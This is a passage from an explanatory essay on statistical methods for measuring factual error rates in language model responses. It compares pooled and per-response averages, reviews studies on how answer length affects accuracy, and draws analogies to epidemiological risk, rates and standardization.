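| Short response | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Long response | 40 | 4 | 10% |

The *pooled average* is the total number of false claims divided by the total number of claims across both responses, 8/50 or 16%. The *per-response average* is the mean of the two responses' error rates, 40% and 10%, which is 25%. The pooled average gives the long response four times the weight of the short one because it has four times as many claims.

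If the long response had the 40% error rate and the short one had 10%, the pooled average would be 17/50, or 34%, while the per-response average would still be 25%. The pooled average is therefore lower than the per-response average when long responses are more accurate than short ones, and higher when they are less accurate.

The choice of rate can reverse the ranking of two systems even if they make the same number of claims on every prompt. In the next example, systems D and E each make 10 claims on one prompt and 40 on another.

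| | 10-claim response | 40-claim response | Pooled average | Per-response average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System D | 40% false | 10% false | 16% | 25% |
| System E | 10% false | 30% false | 26% | 20% |

D is better by the pooled average and E by the per-response average. D also has fewer errors per response, 4 to E's 6.5. Errors per response equals the pooled average multiplied by the mean number of claims per response. The same calculation doesn't work with the per-response average. Multiplying D's per-response average by its 25 claims per response would give 6.25 errors instead of 4.

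Published methods use both per-response and pooled averages. FActScore averages over responses, so a biography with 10 claims counts as much as one with 60. Zhou and colleagues also average over responses. OpenAI describes its measure for GPT-5.5 Instant as the percentage of claims "across responses" with an error, which suggests that it pools claims from all responses. A FActScore-style error rate and an OpenAI claim error rate could therefore differ even with the same responses, extractor and grader.

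A response that makes no claims, such as a refusal, doesn't change the pooled average because it adds no errors or claims to the totals. Its own claim error rate is 0/0, which is undefined, so an evaluator who averages over responses has to leave it out or assign it a value. If 20 of 100 responses are refusals and the other 80 have an average claim error rate of 10%, the per-response average is 10% without the refusals and 8% if each counts as zero.

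### Informative cluster size

Statisticians have studied the difference between these averages in other kinds of grouped data. A *cluster* is a group of related observations, such as the teeth in one person's mouth or the claims in one response. Cluster size is *informative* when the outcome is related to the number of observations in the cluster.

Williamson, Datta and Satten used a standard example, dental health, in a 2003 paper on the problem. People with severe gum disease lose teeth, so those with the least healthy teeth often have the fewest left. Suppose one person has 28 teeth, of which 2 are diseased, and another has 8, of which 4 are diseased. The disease rate across all the teeth is 6/36, or 17%, which describes the typical tooth. The average rate per person is 29%, which describes the typical person's teeth.

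Williamson, Datta and Satten's method weights each observation by the inverse of its cluster's size, so every cluster has the same total weight. For a simple error rate, with responses as clusters, this gives the per-response average. Each claim in a 10-claim response has a weight of 1/10, and each claim in a 40-claim response has a weight of 1/40.

The pooled average is also the probability that a claim drawn at random from all the claims in the test set is false. The per-response average is the probability of getting a false claim by first picking a response at random, then picking one of its claims at random.

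The gap between the averages has a simple formula:

Pooled average − per-response average = Cov(*n*, *p*) / mean of *n*

Here *n* is the number of claims in a response, *p* is the share of them that are false, and Cov(*n*, *p*) is their covariance, which is positive if longer responses tend to have higher error rates. In the first two-response example, the covariance is −2.25 and the mean number of claims is 25. The gap is −2.25/25, or −9 percentage points, the difference between 16% and 25%. If response length is unrelated to the claim error rate, the covariance is zero and the two averages are equal.

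Researchers face the same choice in cluster-randomized trials, which assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment. The average effect per patient gives large hospitals more weight, while the average effect per hospital weights them all equally. If a treatment works better in large hospitals, the two effects differ. They are different *estimands*, or quantities that a study sets out to estimate, so the difference doesn't mean that either is biased. Researchers should choose between them before analyzing the data.

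A hospital usually has about the same number of patients whichever treatment it receives, but the number of claims in a language model's response depends on the model as well as the prompt. The pooled averages of two models can therefore give the same prompts different weights.

Suppose systems F and G both get 2% of their claims wrong on an easy prompt and 20% wrong on a hard one. F makes 40 claims on the easy prompt and 10 on the hard one, while G does the reverse. Both have a per-response average of 11%, but F's pooled average is 2.8/50, or 5.6%, and G's is 8.2/50, or 16.4%.

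The pooled averages correctly describe the text each system wrote, and G's text does contain about three times as many errors. But they would mislead someone who wanted to know which system is more likely to be right about a given subject. The per-response average avoids this problem because it gives each prompt the same weight for both systems. Length can still affect it, since a model that adds more obscure details to an answer may get more of them wrong.

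Evaluators can check for informative cluster size by reporting both averages, which requires no extra annotation. If the averages differ by more than sampling error would explain, the claim error rate varies with the number of claims in a response.

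## How the claim error rate changes as answers get longer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for answers of different lengths and found that the claim error rate rises with length. The longer answers therefore had more errors per response both because they contained more claims and because a larger share of those claims was wrong.

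They used the 183 people from the FActScore study and 140 other topics, such as the Hendra virus. They asked for answers of around 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words on each one and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Their grader checked each claim against a Wikipedia page and, if it found no support there, ran one Google search. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 89% of 786 claims.

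Factual precision for the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other topics, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. The table shows the biography figures as error rates, with estimated error counts that assume 15 claims per 100 words at every length.

| Words requested | Claims | Claim error rate | Errors per response | Errors if the rate had stayed at 5.5% | Error rate of the added text |
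|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5.5% | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| 200 | 30 | 7.8% | 2.3 | 1.7 | 10.1% |
| 500 | 75 | 9.5% | 7.1 | 4.1 | 10.6% |

A 500-word biography has about 8.6 times as many errors as a 100-word one. The extra claims multiply the errors by 5, and the higher claim error rate multiplies them by another 1.7. For the other topics, the factors are 5 and 1.6. These ratios don't depend on the assumed number of claims per word, as long as it is the same at both lengths. If longer answers have fewer claims per word because they contain more padding, errors per response grow more slowly.

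The last column assumes that a longer biography contains everything in the shorter one. On that assumption, the added text has nearly twice the error rate of the first 100 words, but that rate hardly changes between 200 and 500 words. Precision falls steadily because a very accurate opening makes up less and less of the answer. Another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation, with precision of 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across all sentences after the first.

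The decline is well established for biographies but less so for the other topics. If claims in the same response have an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and each length is a separate sample, the difference between 100 and 500 words has a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point for biographies and 0.7 for the other topics. The observed differences are 4.0 and 1.2 points, respectively. Using the same prompts at both lengths probably makes the standard errors smaller than these estimates.

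### Do early errors cause later ones?

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline, all on biographies. The first was that early errors lead to later ones, as in the compounding-error argument. They marked each claim as right or wrong and measured the correlation between claims at different distances within a response. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighboring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result, and Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.18 between neighbors. Some of the correlation between neighbors may come from the extractor, which can turn one wrong detail into two adjacent claims.

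They also changed facts in the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. In one example, they moved Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the first sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Precision of the second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Precision of all sentences after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

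The altered sentence had almost no effect on the accuracy of the rest of the biography. But little in an actor's biography depends on the exact date of birth, and most claims in the altered sentences were still true. A wrong profession or a confusion between two people could cause more errors. Errors that followed from earlier ones were common in the older FActScore biographies.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then relied on it later in the answer. When they corrected the fact and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

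Replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much as correcting it did, so the reduction after a correction is not strong evidence that errors spread. Among the 97 answers where the model continued after both replacements, 45% had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. Sadi and colleagues had selected answers that already contained later errors, so almost any new continuation was likely to have fewer.

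When asked the original questions again from scratch, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly. The models knew little about these subjects, which could explain both the first error and the later ones. Running totals differ because every step uses the previous result.

### Does a longer context make claims less reliable?

The second explanation was that models become less accurate when they have to take more preceding text into account. Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life and ranged from 100 to 500 words. They graded only the second section, which covered the person's career in 200 words.

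GPT-4o's precision hardly changed as the amount of earlier text grew. With early life first, it went from 92.5% after about 100 words to 92.3% after about 400. With personal life first, it was 92.5% after about 150 words and 92.8% after about 450. This is good evidence that a few hundred words of earlier text don't make GPT-4o less accurate, but it can't rule out an effect over many thousands of words.

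### Running out of well-known facts

The third explanation was that a model begins with the facts it knows best and turns to facts it knows less well as it has to write more. To test this, Zhao and colleagues kept each answer at 400 words and varied how much it covered. Some prompts asked for 400 words on one part of a person's life, and others asked for 200 words on each of two parts. The researchers compared the same pairs of topics in both conditions.

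| Topics | Claim error rate, 400 words on one topic | Claim error rate, 200 words on each of two |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 14.0% | 11.7% |
| Early life and personal life | 17.5% | 14.7% |

The remaining pair, personal life and career, showed a similar difference. If the 400-word text on a topic contains the 200-word text, the second 200 words have an error rate of about 16% for the first pair and 20% for this one. This may also explain why the added text in ordinary biographies has a fairly constant error rate. There, the model can move to a new topic instead of adding more detail to the same one.

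Running out of well-known facts is the best supported of the three explanations, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment can't measure which facts GPT-4o has learned. One of the published examples also fits this explanation poorly, because the longer answer gives a less accurate version of a fact that was already in the shorter one. GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru says he was chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010, while the 200-word version says he took the post in 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as wrong.

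The grader may also account for part of the decline. It counts a claim as an error if it finds no support, and support is harder to find for obscure facts. If longer answers contain more obscure claims, their measured error rate will rise even if those claims are true. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their grader may lack sources for specialized knowledge. Having people check a sample of the unsupported claims at each length would show how much this affects the measured error rate.

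Models can also run out of material when they work from a supplied text. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) had language models rewrite doctors' messages to patients in a more empathetic tone. When the original was shorter than 200 characters, the rewrite contained 1.45 to 1.9 times as many facts, depending on the model. When it was longer than 600 characters, the number of facts barely changed. For most of the models, precision was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on short messages than on long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also added facts to short messages, but its precision stayed between 90% and 95%, so adding text doesn't necessarily raise the error rate.

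### Errors by position in the answer

Other studies have found more errors late in an answer. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that unfaithful content is concentrated near the end of long summaries, such as 800-word ones. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), three models mentioned more nonexistent objects later in their image descriptions. However, Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Yiyang Zhou and others that found longer image descriptions don't lead to more hallucinations.

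A model that summarizes a document or describes an image doesn't depend on remembered facts, so running out of them can't fully explain these results. It might still run out of obvious things to mention.

ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, fixed the facts in advance. They gave 16 small models prompts that each asked for five facts about a topic. Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth. The models couldn't choose to start with what they knew best, so the decline seems to support a different explanation, and ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once makes recall harder.

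But the later questions may also have been harder. A language model wrote all five from a Wikipedia article, and it may have started with the most prominent facts. Ul Islam and colleagues also asked each question separately, so comparing the accuracy at each position with the accuracy on the same questions asked separately would show how much of the decline comes from order.

They also found that correct and incorrect answers came in runs. Accuracy was 57% after four correct answers in a row and 24% after three wrong ones. They interpret this as momentum, but half of their topics were among Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half among its least viewed. That mix of familiar and obscure topics would produce runs even if no answer influenced another.

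Some errors seem to accumulate at a steady rate. *Lost in Stories* (2026) counts contradictions in long stories and finds that the number per 1,000 words stays roughly constant as the stories get longer. However, the model invents these plots, so it can't run out of true facts about them.

### Errors by conversation turn

Error rates can also change as a conversation gets longer. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on three-turn conversations in which another language model wrote the follow-up questions. The claim error rate rose over the conversation in law, medicine and research, where they checked up to five cited claims per response. For coding, they judged whole responses instead, and the share containing an error fell.

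They attribute the rise to models repeating their own mistakes. On research questions, the share of incorrect first-turn references that appeared again later ranged from 4% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20% for GPT-5.2. Repetition explains some of the later errors, but the follow-up questions may explain more. In the legal conversations, for example, the instructions called for a specific question that built on the discussion, which would push the model toward details it knows less well.

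Fan and colleagues say the error rate falls in coding conversations because the task narrows, from building a program to fixing one function. A narrower task usually needs less code, so the response error rate could fall even if each line were as likely to be wrong as before.

### A prompt that lowered the response error rate

In one experiment, Fujikawa and Sato found that far fewer responses contained a hallucination when prompts about factual topics specified a length and structure. When they asked for about 180 words on three numbered aspects, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 83.6% without such an instruction to 12.3% for Mistral Nemo 12B, and from 72.8% to 14.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. When they asked for about 750 words on ten aspects, it fell further, to 7.0% and 3.6% respectively.

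These are response error rates, which would normally rise with length. At 15 claims per 100 words, a 750-word answer makes about 110 claims. If errors were independent, a response error rate of 3.6% would mean Llama got only one claim in 3,000 wrong. GPT-4o got about one in 32 wrong in Zhao and colleagues' 500-word answers on similar topics. Strong clustering of errors would narrow this gap, but the grader more likely missed many small mistakes.

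The grader, GPT-5 mini, gave one verdict per response, without a reference answer or a web search. It may have marked long answers correct when they were mostly right but contained some errors. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) finds that GPT-4o gets worse at detecting errors as responses get longer, especially errors in the middle. That test used responses of at least 1,000 tokens, so it is weak evidence about the shorter responses here.

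The instruction probably changed the content as well. The same grader could detect errors, since it had flagged most responses to the original prompts. Asking a model for numbered aspects with several sentences of explanation may lead it to write general statements instead of names and dates. Fujikawa and Sato also suggest that the prompt may have changed which claims the models made. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of structure.

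### Requested and natural length

Zhao and colleagues set the length of each answer. In ordinary use, the model usually determines the length, which depends on the subject. This *natural length* can relate to accuracy differently than *requested length* does.

Suppose a model writes about a famous person and an obscure one.

| | 10 claims requested | 50 claims requested |
|---|---|---|
| Famous person | 2% false | 4% false |
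| Obscure person | 20% false | 30% false |

Requesting more claims raises the claim error rate for both people. But if the model chooses the length, it may write 50 claims about the famous person and 10 about the obscure one. The long answer then has an error rate of 4% and the short one 20%, so longer answers look more accurate.

The relationship can also go the other way. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that wrong answers to factual questions tend to be longer than correct ones, perhaps because models produce long, evasive text when they lack the answer. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared a model's answers when it was prompted to be concise or wordier, using the same retrieved texts. Longer answers were less faithful to the texts. The correlation between length and faithfulness was −0.56 on one set of questions and about −0.25 on two others, where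 the samples were too small to rule out chance.

Systems also differ in how long their answers naturally are. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, GPT-5.2 cited more sources and made more claims at its highest reasoning setting than with reasoning off, but its claim error rate was lower (26% versus 46%). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also makes more claims than GPT-5.4 and gets a smaller share of them wrong. These results are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which compares longer and shorter answers from the same model. That model dates from 2024, and newer models that know more may be able to write longer answers before their accuracy falls.

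Even in an experiment, a model may not produce the requested length. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) cites LIFEBench, a test in which models struggled to meet precise length requirements. When Fujikawa and Sato asked for 750 words, the two models trained to follow instructions averaged 922 and 983 tokens, close to the request. Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such training, averaged 391 tokens.

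Sorting the answers by actual length would bring back the problem with natural length, because the model may stop early on subjects it has little information about. It is safer to compare all the answers to the 100-word request with all the answers to the 500-word request, and to report the average length of each group. Clinical researchers do the same when they compare patients by assigned treatment, whether or not the patients took it.

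## Risk, rate and exposure in epidemiology and in text

Comparing drugs in clinical trials often raises the same problem as comparing answers of different lengths. If one group takes a drug for a year and another takes a different drug for six months, the first group has more time to develop side effects. In such cases, epidemiologists distinguish between risk and rate.

*Risk* is the share of people who have an event within a stated period. In the textbook chapter *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects*, Rothman (2002) explains why the period matters. A newspaper might report that women aged 60 have a 2% risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. Readers can't interpret that figure without a period, because it is far too high for the next week and probably too low for the rest of the women's lives. A response error rate needs a stated response length for the same reason.

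A *rate* is the number of events divided by *person-time*, the sum of the time each person in the group spent at risk of the event. In one of Rothman's examples, 47 cases in 158 person-months give a rate of 0.30 per person-month, or 3.57 per person-year. A rate can be greater than 1, so it isn't a probability. Rothman compares a rate to speed, since a car can travel at 60 miles per hour without driving for an hour.

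If the rate is constant and each person can have the event only once, the two measures have a simple relationship:

Risk = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

This is the continuous version of the formula for a response with at least one error. For small risks, the risk is close to rate × time. Rothman gives the example of 1,000 people with a death rate of 11 per 1,000 person-years. Multiplying the rate by 20 years gives a risk of 22%, but the actual risk is 19.7%, because fewer people remain alive each year.

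### A trial in which risk and rate disagree

Suppose a trial compares two drugs and follows the patients on drug A for twice as long.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 200 |
| Follow-up per patient | 12 months | 6 months |
| Patients with an event | 30 | 20 |
| Risk | 15% | 10% |
| Person-years | 200 | 100 |
| Rate per person-year | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Drug A has the higher risk and the lower rate. The table counts each patient's full follow-up, even after an event. If it counted follow-up only until the event, and events occurred halfway through follow-up on average, the rates would be 0.16 and 0.21, with Drug A's still lower.

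Both measures are correct. A patient choosing between a year of drug A and six months of drug B has a higher risk with A. But if the patient would take either drug for six months, the risk is lower with A, at 7.8% if A's hazard is constant, compared with 10% for B.

### Exposure-adjusted incidence rates

Drug researchers call events per person-time an *exposure-adjusted incidence rate*. It makes groups comparable when one spent longer on treatment, but only if the hazard is roughly constant, the researchers have a clear rule for repeated events, and follow-up doesn't end for reasons related to the event.

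#### A constant hazard

The hazard is the rate at a particular moment among people who haven't yet had the event. A rate treats 100 people followed for one year the same as ten people followed for ten years, which makes sense only if the hazard is roughly constant.

Suppose 24 of drug A's 30 events occurred in the first six months. Then 12% of A's patients had an event in that period, compared with 10% of B's, so A is worse over the same length of time. A's full-year rate is still only 0.15, because the second six months added 100 person-years and six events.

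*Limitations of the incidence density ratio as approximation of the hazard ratio* (Bender and Beckmann, 2019) gives an example from a trial of the prostate cancer drug enzalutamide. Patients stopped treatment when their disease progressed or a safety concern arose, so the median follow-up for side effects was 17.1 months on the drug and 5.4 months on placebo. The table shows three analyses of hot flashes, each counting only each patient's first hot flash.

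| Measure | Enzalutamide | Placebo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a hot flash | 20.0% | 7.9% | 2.52 |
| First hot flashes per 100 patient-years | 14.7 | 12.4 | 1.19 |
| Hazard | | | 2.29 |

The hazard ratio, which compares patients at the same time since starting treatment, shows a large, statistically significant effect. The ratio of the exposure-adjusted rates shows a small effect that is not significant. The hazard of a first hot flash fell over time, so the longer follow-up on enzalutamide added many months with few events. The hazard ratio may also be biased, because patients who left the trial early may have differed from those who stayed.

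Bender and Beckmann also simulated trials with rising and falling hazards to find out when the ratio of two rates is a good substitute for the hazard ratio. Their rule of thumb depends on how long the control group's follow-up is relative to the treatment group's.

| Control group's relative follow-up | Use the ratio of rates if the control group's risk is |
|---|---|
| Equal | At most 25% |
| 90–100% | At most 10% |
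| 50–90% | At most 1% |
| Below 50% | Never |

The trial of drugs A and B fails this test. One group has half the follow-up of the other and the risks are 10% and 15%, so comparing their rates is fair only if there is separate evidence that the hazards are constant.

#### A rule for repeated events

Researchers use the name "exposure-adjusted incidence rate" for different calculations. *Cardiovascular safety of sitagliptin in patients with type 2 diabetes mellitus* divides the number of patients who had at least one event by the total patient-years, counting each patient's time only up to the first event. *Comprehensive assessment of the safety of olodaterol 5 µg*, on a lung drug, uses the name for the number of events per 100 patient-years.

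The choice of measure can change a trial's conclusion. *Ways of measuring rates of recurrent events* (Glynn and Buring, 1996) discusses a trial in which 153 elderly women drank cranberry juice or a placebo. Researchers tested their urine about once a month for bacteria and white blood cells, which are signs of infection.

| Measure | Cranberry | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Women with at least one positive sample | 43% | 46% |
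| First positive samples per 100 person-months | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| Positive samples, out of all samples | 15.0% | 28.1% |

Counting only first events makes the groups look similar, but the share of samples that were positive was nearly twice as high in the placebo group. Women who drank the juice recovered faster, with 54% of their positive samples followed by a negative one the next month, compared with 28% in the placebo group.

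Counting only first events can also understate a difference. In 1989, elderly people in Boston had 1.75 times as many hospital admissions per person as those in New Haven, but the share with at least one admission was only 1.47 times as high. Similarly, two models can differ more in errors per response than in response error rate, the share of responses with at least one error.

#### Follow-up unrelated to the event

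Follow-up can end through *censoring* or a *competing event*. Censoring means that researchers stop observing a patient who could still have the event being studied, for example because the trial closes. A competing event, such as death, makes the event being studied impossible or ends the recording of it.

Side effects can change the length of follow-up. If one drug's side effects make patients stop taking it, the other group stays on treatment longer and has more time to report problems, as *Important Considerations for Signal Detection and Evaluation* points out.

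Ignoring competing events exaggerates risk. If a side effect has a constant rate *h* and competing events have a constant rate *c*, the risk of the side effect by time *t* is:

Risk = *h* / (*h* + *c*) × (1 − exp(−(*h* + *c*) × *t*))

If a side effect occurs at a rate of 0.2 per year and competing events (death or stopping treatment) occur at a rate of 0.6 per year, the two-year risk of the side effect is 20%. Leaving out the competing events gives 33%, which would be the risk if nobody died or stopped treatment.

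The SAVVY project measured how much this matters in practice. In *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021) applied several methods to 186 types of adverse event in 17 trials. Their benchmark was the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which allows for censoring and competing events and doesn't assume a constant hazard. The Kaplan–Meier method in the table also allows for censoring, but it treats competing events as censoring.

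| Method of estimating risk | Average result relative to the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Share of patients with an event | 0.97 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 1.21 |
| Rate converted to a risk, ignoring competing events | 2.10 |
| Rate converted to a risk, allowing for competing events | 1.13 |

Most of the error in the converted rates came from ignoring competing events, not from assuming a constant hazard. The simple share of patients with an event did well on average, partly because competing events ended follow-up more often than censoring did. But it could still be badly wrong. For one adverse event, the simple share was 1.1% (3 of 274 patients), while the benchmark estimate was 3.7% and the Kaplan–Meier estimate was 21%. Twelve of the 17 trials were of cancer treatments, so the averages may not apply to other diseases.

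Biases in two groups don't reliably cancel out when researchers compare the groups. In a summary of the project, Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024) report that the ratio of two simple shares was close to the benchmark on average but up to three times too high for some events. None of the six safety guidelines they reviewed mentioned competing events.

### Infections per catheter-day and per patient-day

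An exposure-adjusted rate can also mislead when the treatment changes the exposure itself. The best-known example is hospital infections caused by urinary catheters, which are tubes that drain the bladder. According to Cal Hospital Compare (2026), the nationally recognized US measure is infections divided by *catheter-days*, the total number of days that patients had a catheter.

One way to prevent these infections is to remove catheters that patients don't need. Patients who don't need a catheter are often at lower risk than those who must keep one. Suppose a hospital removes the catheters from all its low-risk patients.

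| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-days | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| High-risk catheter-days (8 infections per 1,000) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Low-risk catheter-days (2 infections per 1,000) | 1,000 | 0 |
| Infections | 18 | 16 |
| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 6 | 8 |
| Infections per 10,000 patient-days | 18 | 16 |

Two patients avoid an infection and nobody's risk goes up, but the infection rate per catheter-day rises by a third, while the rate per patient-day falls by 11%.

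*Reporting Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infections* (Wright, Kharasch and colleagues, 2011) studied a group of hospitals before and after a program to reduce catheter use.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter-days per patient-day | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 7.79 | 8.28 |
| Infections per 10,000 patient-days | 28.2 | 23.2 |

The figures are linked by a formula like the one for error density, which equals claim density times the claim error rate:

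Infections per patient-day = catheter-days per patient-day × infections per catheter-day

Infections per patient-day fell by a statistically significant 18%. Infections per catheter-day rose by 6%, which could easily be due to chance. However, when Wright and colleagues compared individual nursing units, they found that reductions in catheter use were significantly associated with increases in the rate per catheter-day. Even if that rate had stayed flat, a hospital that reported only infections per catheter-day would have missed the program's success.

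Fakih, Greene and colleagues (2012), in *Introducing a population-based outcome measure to evaluate the effect of interventions*, simulated 100 programs with a wide range of effects on catheter use and infection risk. Infections fell in 93 programs, but the rate per catheter-day rose in 25 of those. The simulation shows that the rate can rise while infections fall under many conditions, but not how often this happens in real hospitals.

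The rate per catheter-day doesn't always rise. *Reducing urinary catheter use in geriatric patients* (Mrziglod, Saydan and colleagues, 2023) reports on four German wards that cut catheter use by 20%. Infections fell by 11% per catheter-day (from 6.99 to 6.21 per 1,000) and by 29% per patient-day (from 1.34 to 0.95 per 1,000), so the catheter-day rate again improved less. With only 61 infections in total, neither change was statistically significant.

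Fakih, Gould and colleagues, in *Beyond Infection*, still recommend the standard rate per catheter-day for following a unit over time if its catheter use and testing practices are stable. They also note that risk grows the longer a catheter stays in, so ten days in one patient may be more dangerous than two days in each of five. The 2022 update of a US guideline, *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*, advises that patient-days may be the better denominator where catheter use has fallen substantially.

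Neither denominator corrects for how often staff test for infection. In *Dropping the urine culture*, the rate of urine cultures fell by 55% after a hospital changed how it ordered them. Fewer tests can find fewer infections even if just as many patients are infected, much as a grader that checks fewer claims can find fewer errors.

The catheter example also works for text, with almost the same numbers. Suppose each response makes 20 difficult claims, of which 8% are false, and 10 easy ones, of which 2% are false. A response then averages 1.8 errors, and the claim error rate is 6%. Removing the easy claims lowers the average to 1.6 errors but raises the claim error rate to 8%. Unlike an unneeded catheter, though, the deleted claims may have been helpful, and most were true.

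### Responses as patients

The comparison between trials and text works as follows.

| Clinical trial | Text |
|---|---|
| Treatment group | System |
| Patient | Response |
| Length of follow-up | Length in tokens or claims |
| Event | Error |
| Risk | Response error rate |
| Events per patient | Errors per response |
| Events per person-time | Error density or claim error rate |

If we replace each patient with a response and each year with 1,000 tokens, the trial of drugs A and B becomes a test of two systems. System A writes 1,000-token responses and system B writes 500-token ones. If each incorrect response contains one error, A has a response error rate of 15% and an error density of 0.15 per 1,000 tokens. B's figures are 10% and 0.20.

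The claim error rate is a slightly different kind of rate, because each claim can be false only once, so the rate can't exceed 100%. It resembles a hazard measured in steps instead of continuous time.

A response can contain several errors, so evaluators also need a rule for repeated events. Suppose ten responses make 20 claims each. Four of the responses contain seven errors in total, and their first errors are at claims 3, 6, 9 and 12.

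| Errors counted | Claims counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 7/200 = 3.5% |
| First in each response | Up to and including the first error | 4/150 = 2.7% |
| First in each response | All | 4/200 = 2.0% |

The last calculation is a mistake. If a checker stops at the first error, nobody has examined the 50 claims after it, so they don't belong in the denominator. Rothman gives the same rule for person-time, which should include only the time in which an event would have counted.

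A response cut off by a token limit is censored, because the model would have written more and might have made more errors. If the model finishes by itself, the ending is more like a competing event, because no later errors can occur.

Suppose 50 responses contain 10 claims each and another 50 contain 20 each. In each group, 10 responses have an error in the first ten claims. Of the 40 longer responses that are still error-free at that point, 10 have an error later. The response error rate, which is the share of actual responses with an error, is 30/100, or 30%. Treating the short responses as censored gives 1 − 0.80 × 0.75, or 40%. This estimates the share that would have an error if every response had 20 claims, assuming that the short ones would have continued as accurately as the long ones.

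### When the model sets the length

A trial's protocol largely determines how long researchers follow each patient, although the enzalutamide trial shows that a treatment can affect this too. A language model usually determines the length of its own output, so length is partly a result of the system being tested, just as the number of catheter-days is partly a result of a program to remove catheters. Dividing the number of errors by length leaves out the effect of the model writing more or less.

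Accuracy may also vary with length. GPT-4o's claims become less accurate as its answers get longer, so the hazard isn't constant, and dividing errors by the number of claims doesn't fully remove the effect of length.

An evaluator can reduce these problems by requesting the same length from every system, or by scoring only the first ten claims of each response, just as a trial can compare all patients at six months. Stegherr and colleagues found that the biases in their data were generally smaller at earlier cutoffs. But the first ten claims may be only the introduction to a 50-claim answer and the whole of a short one. Evaluators can also reweight the results to a common mix of lengths.

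### Claims written, read and acted on

In a drug trial, the person who takes the drug is the one who has any side effect. An error in a model's response instead harms, if anyone, a reader or someone the reader affects. One response may have thousands of readers or none, and readers may stop before the end.

Suppose 100 people open an answer that makes 20 claims, two of them false. Forty read all of it and 60 stop after five claims, so together they read 1,100 claims. The table shows how the position of the errors affects these readers.

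| | Errors at claims 2 and 18 | Errors at claims 17 and 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim error rate | 10% | 10% |
| False claims read | 140 | 80 |
| Share of claims read that are false | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Readers who see an error | 100% | 40% |

The answer's claim error rate and response error rate are the same in both versions, but the second exposes far fewer readers to an error. Readers may also stop because they notice a mistake, much as patients may leave a trial because of a side effect.

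Reading a claim is different from acting on it. Suppose 30 of the readers each act on one claim. Six choose claim 2, which is false, and the rest choose true claims. Then 20% of the actions are based on a false claim, twice the claim error rate.

This gives four candidate exposures, from the text a model writes to what its readers do.

| Exposure | Resulting rate | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
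| Tokens written | Errors per 1,000 tokens | The response and its errors |
| Claims written | Share of claims that are false | Extracted claims and a verdict on each |
| Claims read | Share of claims read that are false | How much of the response each reader read |
| Claims acted on | Share of claims acted on that are false | What each reader did afterward |

With a standard test set, an evaluator can count only the tokens and claims that the model writes. To count the claims that people read or act on, the evaluator has to observe users or make assumptions about them.

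## Standardizing error rates for content and length

Models make more mistakes about obscure subjects than familiar ones, so a system's claim error rate depends partly on what it writes about. *Standardization* recalculates error rates as if every system had the same mix of content. Epidemiologists use it mostly to adjust for age, because a town with many retired people can have a higher death rate than a younger town even if its death rate is lower at every age.

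Suppose an evaluator sorts the claims of two systems into two groups, or *strata*: common topics and rare topics.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims on common topics | 90% | 50% |
| Share of claims on rare topics | 10% | 50% |
| Claim error rate on common topics | 2% | 1.5% |
| Claim error rate on rare topics | 20% | 15% |
| Claim error rate overall | 3.8% | 8.25% |

The last row is the *crude rate*, the rate before any adjustment. For X, it is 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 20%. Y's crude rate is more than twice X's, although Y is more accurate on both kinds of topic.

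This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a comparison has one result in every stratum and the opposite result overall. It can happen only if the strata have different error rates and the systems have different mixes. Given Y's error rate in each stratum, its crude rate is higher than X's 3.8% whenever more than 17% of its claims are on rare topics.

### Direct standardization

In *direct standardization*, the evaluator chooses a reference mix and applies each system's error rates to it:

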